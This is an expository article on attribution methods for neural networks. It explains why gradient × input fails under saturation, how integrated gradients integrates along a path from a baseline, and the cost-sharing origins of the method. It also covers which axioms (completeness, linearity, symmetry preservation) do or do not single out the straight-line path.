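# Axiomatic attribution for neural networks: path integration from a baseline, sum constraints and computational cost

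## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to the inputs, and why is the gradient not enough?

An attribution method divides one prediction of a neural network among its inputs. If an image classifier labels a photograph "fireboat", the method gives each pixel a number, which is positive if the pixel raised the score for that label and negative if it lowered it. Developers use these numbers to find out why a network made a mistake, and a doctor can use them to see which part of the retina led a network to its grade for a retinal scan. Dozens of methods exist, and they often give different results for the same prediction. In axiomatic attribution, researchers first specify the properties a division should have, such as shares that add up to the right total, and then look for methods that provably have them.

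A widely used definition of attribution comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which named two properties of attribution methods as fundamental and proposed integrated gradients to satisfy them. A network is a function F that takes n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a single number. The definition compares the input x with a baseline x′, a second input that represents the absence of signal, such as an all-black image when x is a photograph. An attribution of F at x relative to x′ is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output. The definition does not specify how to compute the aᵢ.

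Attributions describe how the model makes its predictions, which may not match how the world works. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and the attributions showed that it used the word "charles" as a trigger for "yes or no". The rule is silly, but the network used it, so an attribution that left it out would have described the network less accurately.

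### What a network computes, forwards and backwards

A network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, sums them, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result z through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Running an input through the layers is called the forward pass. In a classifier, the forward pass produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

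Either number can serve as F. Sundararajan and colleagues let F range from 0 to 1, like a probability. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of the class in question. The two can behave differently because a probability also changes when the logit of another class changes.

The gradient of F at x is the list of its n partial derivatives. The i-th entry is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ alone changes by a tiny amount. Across a single layer, the derivative of a unit's output with respect to one of its inputs is the weight between them times the slope of the nonlinearity at z. The chain rule multiplies these factors along every route from an input to the output, then adds up the products. The backward pass computes these sums for all the inputs in one sweep, starting from the output. A ReLU has slope 1 where z is positive and 0 where z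 is negative, so it acts as a gate that either passes the derivative through unchanged or blocks it, and this gating causes most of the problems with gradients.

Much of the gradient's appeal is that a single evaluation, made up of one forward pass and one backward pass, yields all n derivatives, however large n is. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, takes 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Blanking out those numbers one at a time to see how the score changes would take 150,528 forward passes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that methods of this kind can take hours for a single image.

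### From weights to gradient × input

A linear model's prediction is easy to attribute to its inputs, because each input contributes its weight times its value. Ancona and colleagues use a toy forecast of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums invested today in two assets. If x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the forecast is $115,000, of which x₁ contributes 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and x₂ contributes 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. These contributions add up exactly to the forecast, and neither depends on the amount invested in the other asset.

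The weights alone would put x₂ well ahead of x₁, because they measure how much the next dollar put into each would earn. Ancona and colleagues call the weights a local attribution and the products a global one, and note that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. People still confuse them. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast a small chaotic system with known equations, and used those equations to derive what correct sensitivities and attributions should look like. They concluded that the families of methods measure different things and do not approximate one true explanation.

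A deep network has no single weight per input, but it does have a derivative per input, and in a linear model the derivative is the weight. So the obvious move is to put the derivative where the weight stood:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

This is gradient × input. Its inventors first proposed it as a way of getting sharper heatmaps, according to Ancona and colleagues, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point. It costs one gradient evaluation. That still recommends it for large models: *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, uses it by default and cites the single forward and backward pass as one of two reasons. (A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector called an embedding, so the token's score is the embedding multiplied entry by entry with its gradient and summed.)

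### Where the gradient fails: saturation and thresholds

Sundararajan and colleagues need only one variable and one ReLU to break it. Let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with baseline 0 and input 2. At the baseline the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, so f(0) = 0. At the input it receives −1 and returns 0, so f(2) = 1. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and since there is only one variable, x must be responsible for all of it. But the function climbs only as far as x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gate is shut, the derivative is 0, and gradient × input comes to 2 × 0 = 0. The only feature in the model gets no credit for the only thing that happened.

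This is called saturation, where the output has stopped responding to a feature that affected it earlier between the baseline and the input. Smooth functions can saturate too. For example, 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient × input misses about 97% of the change.

Removing features one at a time and measuring the change in output can fail where the gradient does. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network with two inputs, i₁ and i₂, whose output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. At i₁ = i₂ = 1, the gradient is zero for both inputs. Setting either input to 0 also leaves the output unchanged, because the other keeps the sum at 1. Each input therefore looks irrelevant when tested alone, even though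 removing both reduces the output to its minimum.

A threshold produces the opposite error. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output is ReLU(x − 10). When x is below 10, the slope is 0, so gradient × input assigns nothing to x. At x = 10 + ε, for some tiny positive ε, the slope is 1, and gradient × input assigns 10 + ε to x and −10 to the bias. These shares still add up to the output, ε, but x's share has jumped from 0 to just over 10 while the output has barely changed. A heatmap of the inputs would show this jump but not the bias term that offsets it.

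A few values of both functions make the pattern plain. The last column is the change that an account of x ought to explain.

| Function | x | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | Output at x minus output at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 10) | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
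| ReLU(x − 10) | 10.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| ReLU(x − 10) | 12 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 2 |

The early evidence that the gradient fails on real networks, and not only on toy functions, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. They dimmed thirty random photographs to black by multiplying every pixel by a factor α between 0 and 1, and plotted GoogLeNet's score for each image's top label along the way. The score flattened out for every image, and for most by about α = 0.2, so the typical photograph reached nearly its full score at a fifth of its normal brightness. Softmax squashes large values, so some flattening of the probabilities is to be expected, but the logits flattened too. The network may behave differently on photographs much darker than most of its training data, but this hardly affects the case against the gradient, which depends on the stretch near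 the original, normally lit image, where the score barely changes.

The amount of saturation depends on the network. A model that predicts whether a molecule binds to a target was saturated only in the last tenth of the path. The effect was stronger in a language model that, given "the shareholders claimed more", predicted "than" with probability 0.53, clearly because of "more". The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, while integrated gradients assigned it 0.6609.

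The Google researchers suspected that saturation is a sign of successful training rather than bad training, because gradients approach zero once the network has learned a feature well and the input lies far from the point where the decision would flip. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) demonstrates this with hand-built LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time, whose degree of saturation can be adjusted. As saturation increased, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%, while the proportion of blank heatmaps rose from 0.2% to 99.8%. Integrated gradients withstood saturation much better than gradient × input.

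In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rank the internal components of language models by their effect on the output. They caution that gradient methods, which score every component in a single backward pass, may miss the computations that cause the output. This concern applies to components inside the network rather than to input features, and saturation need not be the reason.

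### Why blame needs a baseline

The last column of the table depends on comparing the input with another input, 0. Sundararajan and colleagues base this comparison on how people ordinarily assign blame. When we say that a short circuit caused a fire, we have in mind what would have happened without the short circuit. But a network needs a number for every pixel, so absence has to be represented by an actual input. For object recognition, they propose the black image, for which the network's score is close to zero.

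The investment example had an unstated baseline of zero, since weight times value compares each sum with investing nothing. If the investor had been obliged to put in $90,000 and $1,000 anyway, it would make sense to measure from those amounts instead, and the shares would be 1.05 × 10,000 = $10,500 for x₁ and nothing for x₂. Gradient × input also has a built-in all-zero reference, as Shrikumar and colleagues observe. Sarpong and Commey hold that every additive method (one whose shares aim to sum to the change in output) requires a reference point, whether or not the user picks it. The plain gradient has no reference point and describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, so computing it more carefully would not show how the function behaves further away.

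One remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the derivative along the path from the baseline to the input. In the one-ReLU example, the sum then includes the slope of 1 between 0 and 1, so x receives its full attribution of 1. The other remedy is to pass finite quantities backward through the layers instead of derivatives. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) passes back differences from the baseline's activations, and layer-wise relevance propagation passes back the output score itself.

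### Why axioms

Anyone can see the right attribution for a function of one variable, but nobody can for GoogLeNet, so it is hard to choose between methods by trying them out. One photograph in the 2016 paper shows a reflex camera, which GoogLeNet recognised with a score of 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Either the network was oddly relying on the background, or the gradient was misleading. Blacking out the background regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, which showed that the network was not relying on them and that the gradient was misleading.

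It was lucky that the score did not drop, because a drop could have meant either that the background mattered or merely that the network had never seen a photograph with black patches. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could separate artifacts of the altered data from faults in the model or the attribution method. Choosing the most sensible-looking heatmap does not solve this problem either, because, as Ancona and colleagues warn, people will favour explanations that match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely.

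Sundararajan and colleagues therefore turned to axioms. An axiom concerns the method alone, so one small function can show that a method violates it, with no dataset and no judgement about heatmaps. For example, their axiom sensitivity(a) requires a feature to receive a nonzero share if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows that gradients violate this axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues say the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the method, but not those of the data or the network. Others have since approached the evaluation problem differently, by testing attributions on networks whose workings they know in advance, such as the hand-built LSTMs or the 14 molecular networks of *WOMBAT* (2026).

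## How does integrating gradients along a path from a baseline work?

A path method moves from the baseline to the input x in tiny steps. At each step, it computes the gradient at the current point and multiplies each partial derivative by the change in its feature. A feature's attribution is the sum of its products along the whole path.

Formally, a path is a function γ that returns an input for every number α from 0 to 1, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. For a photograph with a black baseline, it is like a short film that opens on the black image and ends on the photograph, with α as the time. The share of feature i is

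Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · (dγᵢ/dα) dα

The first factor is the partial derivative of F with respect to feature i, taken at the current point on the path. The second is the rate at which feature i is changing at that point. Their product is the rate at which F is changing because of feature i, and the integral adds up that rate over the whole path. A feature gets zero attribution if it doesn't change along the path, however steeply F would respond to it, or if F is flat in its direction whenever it does change.

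The path may have corners. Sundararajan and colleagues specified a smooth path, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that one of the paths in Sundararajan's illustration has a corner, so "smooth" must mean piecewise smooth. They also interpret the definition as covering only monotone paths, along which no feature's value reverses direction.

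### The straight line

Integrated gradients is the path method for the straight line, γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′). If the baseline is black, the film is simply the photograph getting brighter. Each feature now moves at a constant speed, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which can come out of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Since α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average slope along the path. A feature's integrated gradients attribution is therefore its change from the baseline times that average. Gradient × input has the same form, but it always uses a baseline of zero and the slope at the input instead of the average. In a linear model the slope is constant, so the two methods agree when the baseline is zero.

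Integrated gradients and gradient × input give different attributions for the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. Gradient × input gives 0 because the slope at x = 2 is 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path x = 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 until x reaches 1, at α = 1/2, and 0 after that, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

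Path integration works the same way on the two-input network of Shrikumar and colleagues, whose output rises with i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the sum is 2α, so the gradient for each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest. Each input therefore gets an attribution of 1/2, whereas the gradient at (1, 1) and the removal of single inputs both give zero.

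### Why the shares add up

An endpoint gradient can also be too large. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm that buys *a* units of a foreign good at price *p* and exchange rate *c*, and so spends *a* · *p* · *c*. From one quarter to the next, *a* goes from 4 to 5, *p* from 1 to 12 and *c* from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each variable's change by its derivative at the final values gives 18 for *a*, 82.5 for *p* and 30 for *c*, which add up to 130.5. Using the derivatives at the initial values gives 1, 44 and 2, which add up to only 47. Integrating the derivatives along the straight line from the initial to the final values gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

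This is completeness, and every path method has it. The proof takes a few lines. Let g(α) = F(γ(α)) be the output at time α, which is a function of one number only. By the chain rule,

dg/dα = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · (dγᵢ/dα)

The terms on the right are exactly the integrands in the formula for Aᵢ. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0). Hence

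Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, also called the gradient theorem. It does not require the path to be straight or F to be a neural network. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same argument to divide a change in a system-wide quantity among the agents in a simulation.

Sundararajan and colleagues regard completeness as a sanity check on the attributions. They think it matters most when people use the model's score as a number, such as to set insurance premiums, and less when they only want the top label. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the attributions add up to roughly the output itself, and people can interpret them without considering the baseline.

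### When the integral does not exist

The proof relies on the chain rule, so F needs derivatives along the path. A ReLU has no derivative where its input is zero. This is usually harmless, because the path crosses the kink at a single point, which adds nothing to the integral. The saturated function above has a kink at x = 1, and the missing derivative there did not affect the calculation.

Sundararajan and colleagues state the condition as differentiability "almost everywhere", meaning that F is continuous and the points where its partial derivatives are discontinuous have zero volume in the input space. Networks built from ReLUs and pooling layers meet this condition. But the condition is not quite enough, because a line also has zero volume in a space of two or more dimensions, so the entire path can consist of points where the partial derivatives are discontinuous.

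Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example F = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight path runs along the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂. Raising x₁ slightly from there raises the maximum, but lowering it slightly changes nothing, because x₂ still has the original value. The same is true of x₂, so neither partial derivative exists at any point on the path, and integrated gradients is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead require the derivatives to exist almost everywhere *on the path*.

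Software still returns an answer. If max(x₁, x₂) is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the software takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0, as it usually does, x₂ receives the entire attribution. If the same function is written as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, x₁ receives it all. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, gives each input 1/2, because the slope of softplus at 0 is exactly 1/2 however closely it approximates the ReLU.

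A path can stay on a kink even for an ordinary image. If two neighbouring pixels are equally bright and both start from black, they stay equal all the way along the straight line, so a layer that takes their maximum is at its kink throughout. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that if the path avoids the kinks almost everywhere, the attributions of the softplus version converge to those of the ReLU network as the approximation tightens.

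### One total, many splits

Completeness fixes the sum of the shares but not how that sum is divided among the variables. For example, F = x₁²x₂ goes from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 4 × 3 = 12 at the input (2, 3). Its partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂ for x₁ and x₁² for x₂.

On the straight line, x₁ = 2α and x₂ = 3α. The slope for x₁ is 2 · 2α · 3α = 12α², which averages 4, and x₁ changes by 2, so its share is 8. The slope for x₂ is 4α², which averages 4/3, and x₂ changes by 3, so its share is 4.

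If x₁ changes first, from 0 to 2, while x₂ stays at 0, the output stays at 0 and x₁ gets an attribution of 0. x₂ then rises from 0 to 3 with x₁ fixed at 2. The slope with respect to x₂ is 4 throughout, so x₂ gets an attribution of 12. If x₂ changes first instead, it gets 0 because x₁² is still 0, and x₁ gets 12.

| Path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 8 | 4 | 12 |
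| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Mean of the two corner paths | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The last row shows the split given by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. On the curved path x₁ = 2αᵏ, x₂ = 3α, the share of x₂ is 12/(2k + 1). Setting k = 1 gives the straight line, k = 1/2 gives the even split, and other values of k can give x₂ any other share strictly between 0 and 12. All of these paths are monotone and satisfy completeness, so checking that the attributions add up correctly tests the arithmetic but doesn't show whether the split is sensible.

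For a product of powers with the baseline at zero, integrated gradients divides the total in proportion to the exponents, here 2 to 1, which gives (8, 4) rather than (6, 6). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this fair. They think it would be naive to divide the credit equally when one factor has the exponent 100 and the other has the exponent 1. The case for equal division is that the product is zero unless both features move, so each is indispensable. The two arguments are about different questions, and completeness cannot decide between them because both divisions have the same sum.

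The path matters here because the slope for one feature depends on the value of the other. When F is a sum of functions of one variable each, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, feature i gets fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ) on any path. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) includes a theorem covering this case. Deep networks are not sums of this kind, which is largely why they are useful.

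Some people doubt that completeness is worth having. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from an AI safety organisation, recommends integrated gradients for measuring how strongly features in one layer of a network affect features in the next. One commenter replied that nobody needs completeness and that no reasonable method delivers it. Another answered that numbers without a fixed total can hardly be called attributions. The table partly supports the first commenter, because completeness rules out so little on its own, but it does rule out the zero that gradient × input returned for the saturated function.

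### Sharing a telephone bill

The formula is much older than deep learning. In the 1960s the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley were studying what they called nonatomic games, which have infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, set out axioms for what each part of such a crowd contributes, and their book on the subject followed in 1974. (Apollo Research traces integrated gradients to a 2004 paper by Eric Friedman, which is thirty years too late.)

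Billera, Heath and Raanan were the first to share out a cost this way, in 1978, according to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988). Their paper, *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, deals with an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and must charge many small users fair rates that cover the whole cost. In 1982 Billera and Heath, and independently Mirman and Tauman, restated the axioms in terms of cost functions instead of games.

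Suppose phone calls cost 10 cents a minute for the first 600 minutes and 2 cents a minute after that. One department uses 400 minutes and another uses 600, so their combined bill is $60 + $8 = $68. Charging every minute at the price of the last one, 2 cents, would bring in only $20. Charging the departments in the order they called would make the first one pay for most of the expensive minutes. The Aumann–Shapley rule scales both demands up together from zero to full size and charges the average cost of an extra minute along the way. An extra minute costs 10 cents for the first 60% of the way and 2 cents for the remaining 40%, which averages 6.8 cents. The departments therefore pay $27.20 and $40.80, which add up to the full $68.

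This is the saturation problem again. The last minute costs little, and the gradient vanishes at a brightly lit photograph, because in both cases most of the function's increase happens earlier. The terms correspond as follows.

| Sharing a cost | Attributing a prediction |
|---|---|
| Quantity that user i demands | Value of feature i |
| Total cost | Output of the network |
| No demand from anyone | Baseline |
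| Price per unit | Average partial derivative along the straight line |
| Amount that user i pays | Attribution of feature i |
| Charges cover the cost exactly | Completeness |

*On the Discrete Version of the Aumann–Shapley Cost‐Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2005) gives another way to see the rule for goods that come in whole units. This version treats each unit as a separate player, computes its Shapley value, and charges each user the sum of the values of the units they consume. In the telephone example, the players would be minutes rather than departments.

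The correspondence with cost sharing is imperfect. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the cost-sharing theorems assume a starting point of zero demand at zero cost, a cost function that has continuous derivatives and never falls as demand rises, and no negative shares. Attribution for a network can start from any baseline, and the network's gradient can be discontinuous. Its output can also fall as a pixel gets brighter, so some attributions must be negative. The formula and the completeness proof still hold, but the claim that only path methods satisfy the usual axioms needs revision.

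Sun and Sundararajan dealt with the starting point in 2011, six years before Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to deep networks. They warn against handling a nonzero baseline x′ by computing the shares from zero to x and subtracting the shares from zero to x′. This is equivalent to integrating along a path from x′ back to zero and then out to x, so the result depends on how the function behaves along that detour.

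### The 2017 applications

Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated integrated gradients on five kinds of network. They gave few examples, nobody knew the correct attributions in advance, and they did not measure how often the method was right. This is consistent with how little they trusted empirical tests.

For GoogLeNet, Sundararajan and colleagues computed integrated gradients for the top label's score using a black baseline, summed each pixel's attributions over the three colour channels, and scaled the photograph's pixels by the result. They compared these images with ones made using gradient × input and judged by eye that integrated gradients picked out the object's distinctive features better. Ancona and colleagues warn about this kind of visual evidence.

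The second network grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. On the retinal scan that Sundararajan and colleagues show, the attributions concentrate on a few small spots that match visible lesions. The edges of the lesions have positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, from which they infer that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. They may be right, but a network that detected dark centres could produce the same attributions, because with a black baseline, a negative attribution means that brightening those pixels from black lowered the score on average.

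The baseline for the two language models was zeroed embeddings. In the question classifier that had learned the "charles" trigger, many attributions went to phrases that hand-written rules already use, such as "how many" for a number. The attributions also suggested a new rule, that "total number" signals a numeric answer. Sundararajan and colleagues then attributed each output word of an English-to-German translation system to the input words. They attributed "und" mostly to "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning". These results are reassuring, but such easy word pairs are a weak test of the method.

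The chemistry models score a molecule's activity against a target from inputs describing its individual atoms and every pair of atoms, bonded or not. For one molecule, the bonded pairs contributed 46% of the score and all the other pairs −3%. These percentages make sense only because of completeness. If the baseline score was close to zero, the remaining 57% must come from the individual atoms.

The most convincing result came from another version of the chemistry network. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, which a chemist would not expect. Sundararajan and colleagues examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed identically. The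 researchers had used the attributions to find a fault that they could then confirm independently. The result is weaker evidence for integrated gradients in particular, because atoms that the network treats identically also have identical gradients, so gradient × input would have shown the same pattern.

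## Which axioms do path methods satisfy, and do the axioms single out one method?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients by claiming that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. Both claims are false. Later authors repaired them by adding axioms, so the case for integrated gradients now depends on how reasonable those added axioms are.

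### The six axioms

In the table, A(F) is the attribution a method gives for the network F at input x with baseline x′, and Aᵢ is feature i's share.

| Axiom | Requirement | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If x and x′ differ only in feature i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0 | Gradient × input |
| Dummy, or sensitivity(b) | If F does not depend on feature i, then Aᵢ = 0 | Splitting the total equally among all features |
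| Implementation invariance | If F and G have the same output for every input, then A(F) = A(G) | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Completeness | Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′) | Removing one feature at a time |
| Linearity | A(aF + bG) = a·A(F) + b·A(G) | Rescaling gradient × input to the right total |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping features i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ | Changing the features one at a time in a fixed order |

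Sensitivity(a) requires a method to give some credit to a feature that is the only possible cause of a change in the output. The dummy axiom requires it to give no credit to a feature that has no effect. Splitting credit equally among all features breaks the dummy axiom because features with no effect also get a share.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance because training from different initial weights can produce different final weights that compute the same function, and they think attributions should not depend on that difference. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can give two such networks different attributions because they replace derivatives with finite differences, which do not obey the chain rule. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom mathematically, but software can still violate it when the path stays on a kink, as with the two ways of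 writing max(x₁, x₂).

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the input. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives each an attribution of 1. This violates completeness because the attributions add up to 2, while the output changed by only 1.

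Linearity means that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Rescaling gradient × input so that the attributions have the right sum breaks this axiom. At (1, 1), the rescaled method gives (1, 0) for x₁² and (0, 1) for x₂, so linearity requires (1, 1) for x₁² + x₂. Gradient × input gives (2, 1) for that function, which rescales to (4/3, 2/3).

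Symmetry preservation requires equal credit for two features if swapping them doesn't change the function and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. For example, x₁ and x₂ must get equal credit in sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) when both go from 0 to 1. A path that changes x₁ before x₂ violates this axiom, since for F = x₁x₂ it gives all the credit to x₂ when going from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

Every path method satisfies completeness, by the gradient theorem. It also satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, because it uses only the network's partial derivatives. Symmetry preservation depends on the path. Integrated gradients satisfies it because its path is a straight line. If two features are equal at the baseline and at the input, they stay equal along that line, where a function symmetric in them has the same partial derivative for both.

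Sundararajan and colleagues argued that completeness implies sensitivity(a), since if only one feature differs from the baseline, its attribution must equal the whole change in output. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this follows only if the unchanged features receive zero attribution. A monotone path guarantees this, because a feature with the same value at both ends stays constant along the path. On a non-monotone path, the feature's value can change and then return, so it can receive nonzero attribution.

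For example, let F = x₁(1 − x₂), which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 0). Take the path that goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the way up, because x₁ is 0, and on the way across, because x₂ is 1. It rises to 1 only on the way down, while x₂ is changing. So x₁ gets a share of 0 and x₂ gets a share of 1, although only x₁ differs between the baseline and the input.

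### Friedman's theorem and the assumption that networks violate

The claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance rests on a theorem from economics. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods, possibly over infinitely many paths. Implementation invariance holds automatically in economics because the cost function has no layers.

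For a given input and baseline, the dummy and linearity axioms imply that the share of feature i depends only on the model's partial derivative with respect to i. If two models F and G have the same partial derivative with respect to i everywhere, then F − G does not depend on i. The share of i in F − G is therefore zero by the dummy axiom, so its shares in F and G are equal by linearity. Linearity also makes the share a weighted sum of the derivative over many points. If shares can't be negative, neither can the weights. Completeness then forces the weights for the different features to form a flow from the baseline to the input, which splits into monotone paths.

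Friedman's theorem applies to costs that never fall as demand rises, but attributions for networks must allow negative shares. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this makes the 2017 claim false. Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0) and the same detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Along the detour, the output stays at 0 until x₁ moves, rises to 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, and falls back to 0 as x₂ returns to 0, so the shares are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. A monotone path has to keep x₂ at 0, where the output is always 0, so any monotone path or average of monotone paths gives shares of (0, 0). The detour satisfies all four axioms but is not such an average.

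One response would be to count methods that use non-monotone paths as path methods too. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the claim would then be true, but it would be of little use even if it were. They also consider paths that go clockwise around the unit square n times before taking the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For F = x₁x₂, each lap adds 1 to the share of x₁ and subtracts 1 from the share of x₂, so the shares are ½ + n and ½ − n. After a thousand laps, x₁ gets 1,000.5 and x₂ gets −999.5. The shares still add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

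Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no share be negative if F never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. The detour violates this axiom because x₁x₂ never falls as x₁ or x₂ rises between 0 and 1, yet x₂ gets a share of −1. Only averages of monotone path methods satisfy the new axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy.

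The axiom about functions that never decrease does not apply directly to most networks, which decrease in places. The proof therefore adds a linear function to F, steep enough that the sum never decreases, and applies Friedman's theorem to the sum. It then uses linearity to subtract the linear part. This works for functions with continuous derivatives, and a further theorem extends the result to ReLU and max networks if almost all the paths avoid the kinks.

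The axiom is hard to reject for pixels. If brightening any pixel from black could only raise the score, it would be strange to report that a pixel lowered it. But non-monotone paths are useful for units inside the network. An internal unit's activation can rise and fall as the input moves in a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues note that conductance, which attributes the output to internal units, is a path method along such a path.

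### Why symmetry does not force a straight line

The repaired theorem still allows every monotone path. The 2017 paper justified the straight line as the only path that preserves symmetry, but *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) showed that other paths do too.

Symmetry preservation does not single out the straight-line path, because it applies to features i and j only when they have the same value at the baseline and the same value at the input. Lerma and Lucas prove that a strictly monotone path must keep such features equal at every point. For a photograph with a black baseline, two equally bright pixels must brighten together. But the axiom doesn't restrict pixels of different brightness, so a method can use the straight line when the values match and some other path when they don't.

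Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example for two features with values between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(α) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · α^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

If both features change by the same amount, they have the same exponent and move along the diagonal. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, ½), the exponents are 1 and ¼, so x₂ moves earlier than x₁. This path method and the straight-line method both preserve symmetry, but they divide the total of ½ for F = x₁x₂ differently. This path gives attributions of (0.4, 0.1), while the straight line gives (0.25, 0.25).

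Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to replace the straight line with it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), however, proposes an alternative with a practical purpose, an adaptive path to reduce noise in heatmaps. It also proves that any path that keeps symmetric features equal throughout is symmetry-preserving.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger symmetry axiom, which requires that swapping the values of two symmetric features also swaps their shares. This axiom does not single out one method either, because a method can satisfy it by taking any path for one pair of endpoints and the mirror image of that path for the mirrored pair.

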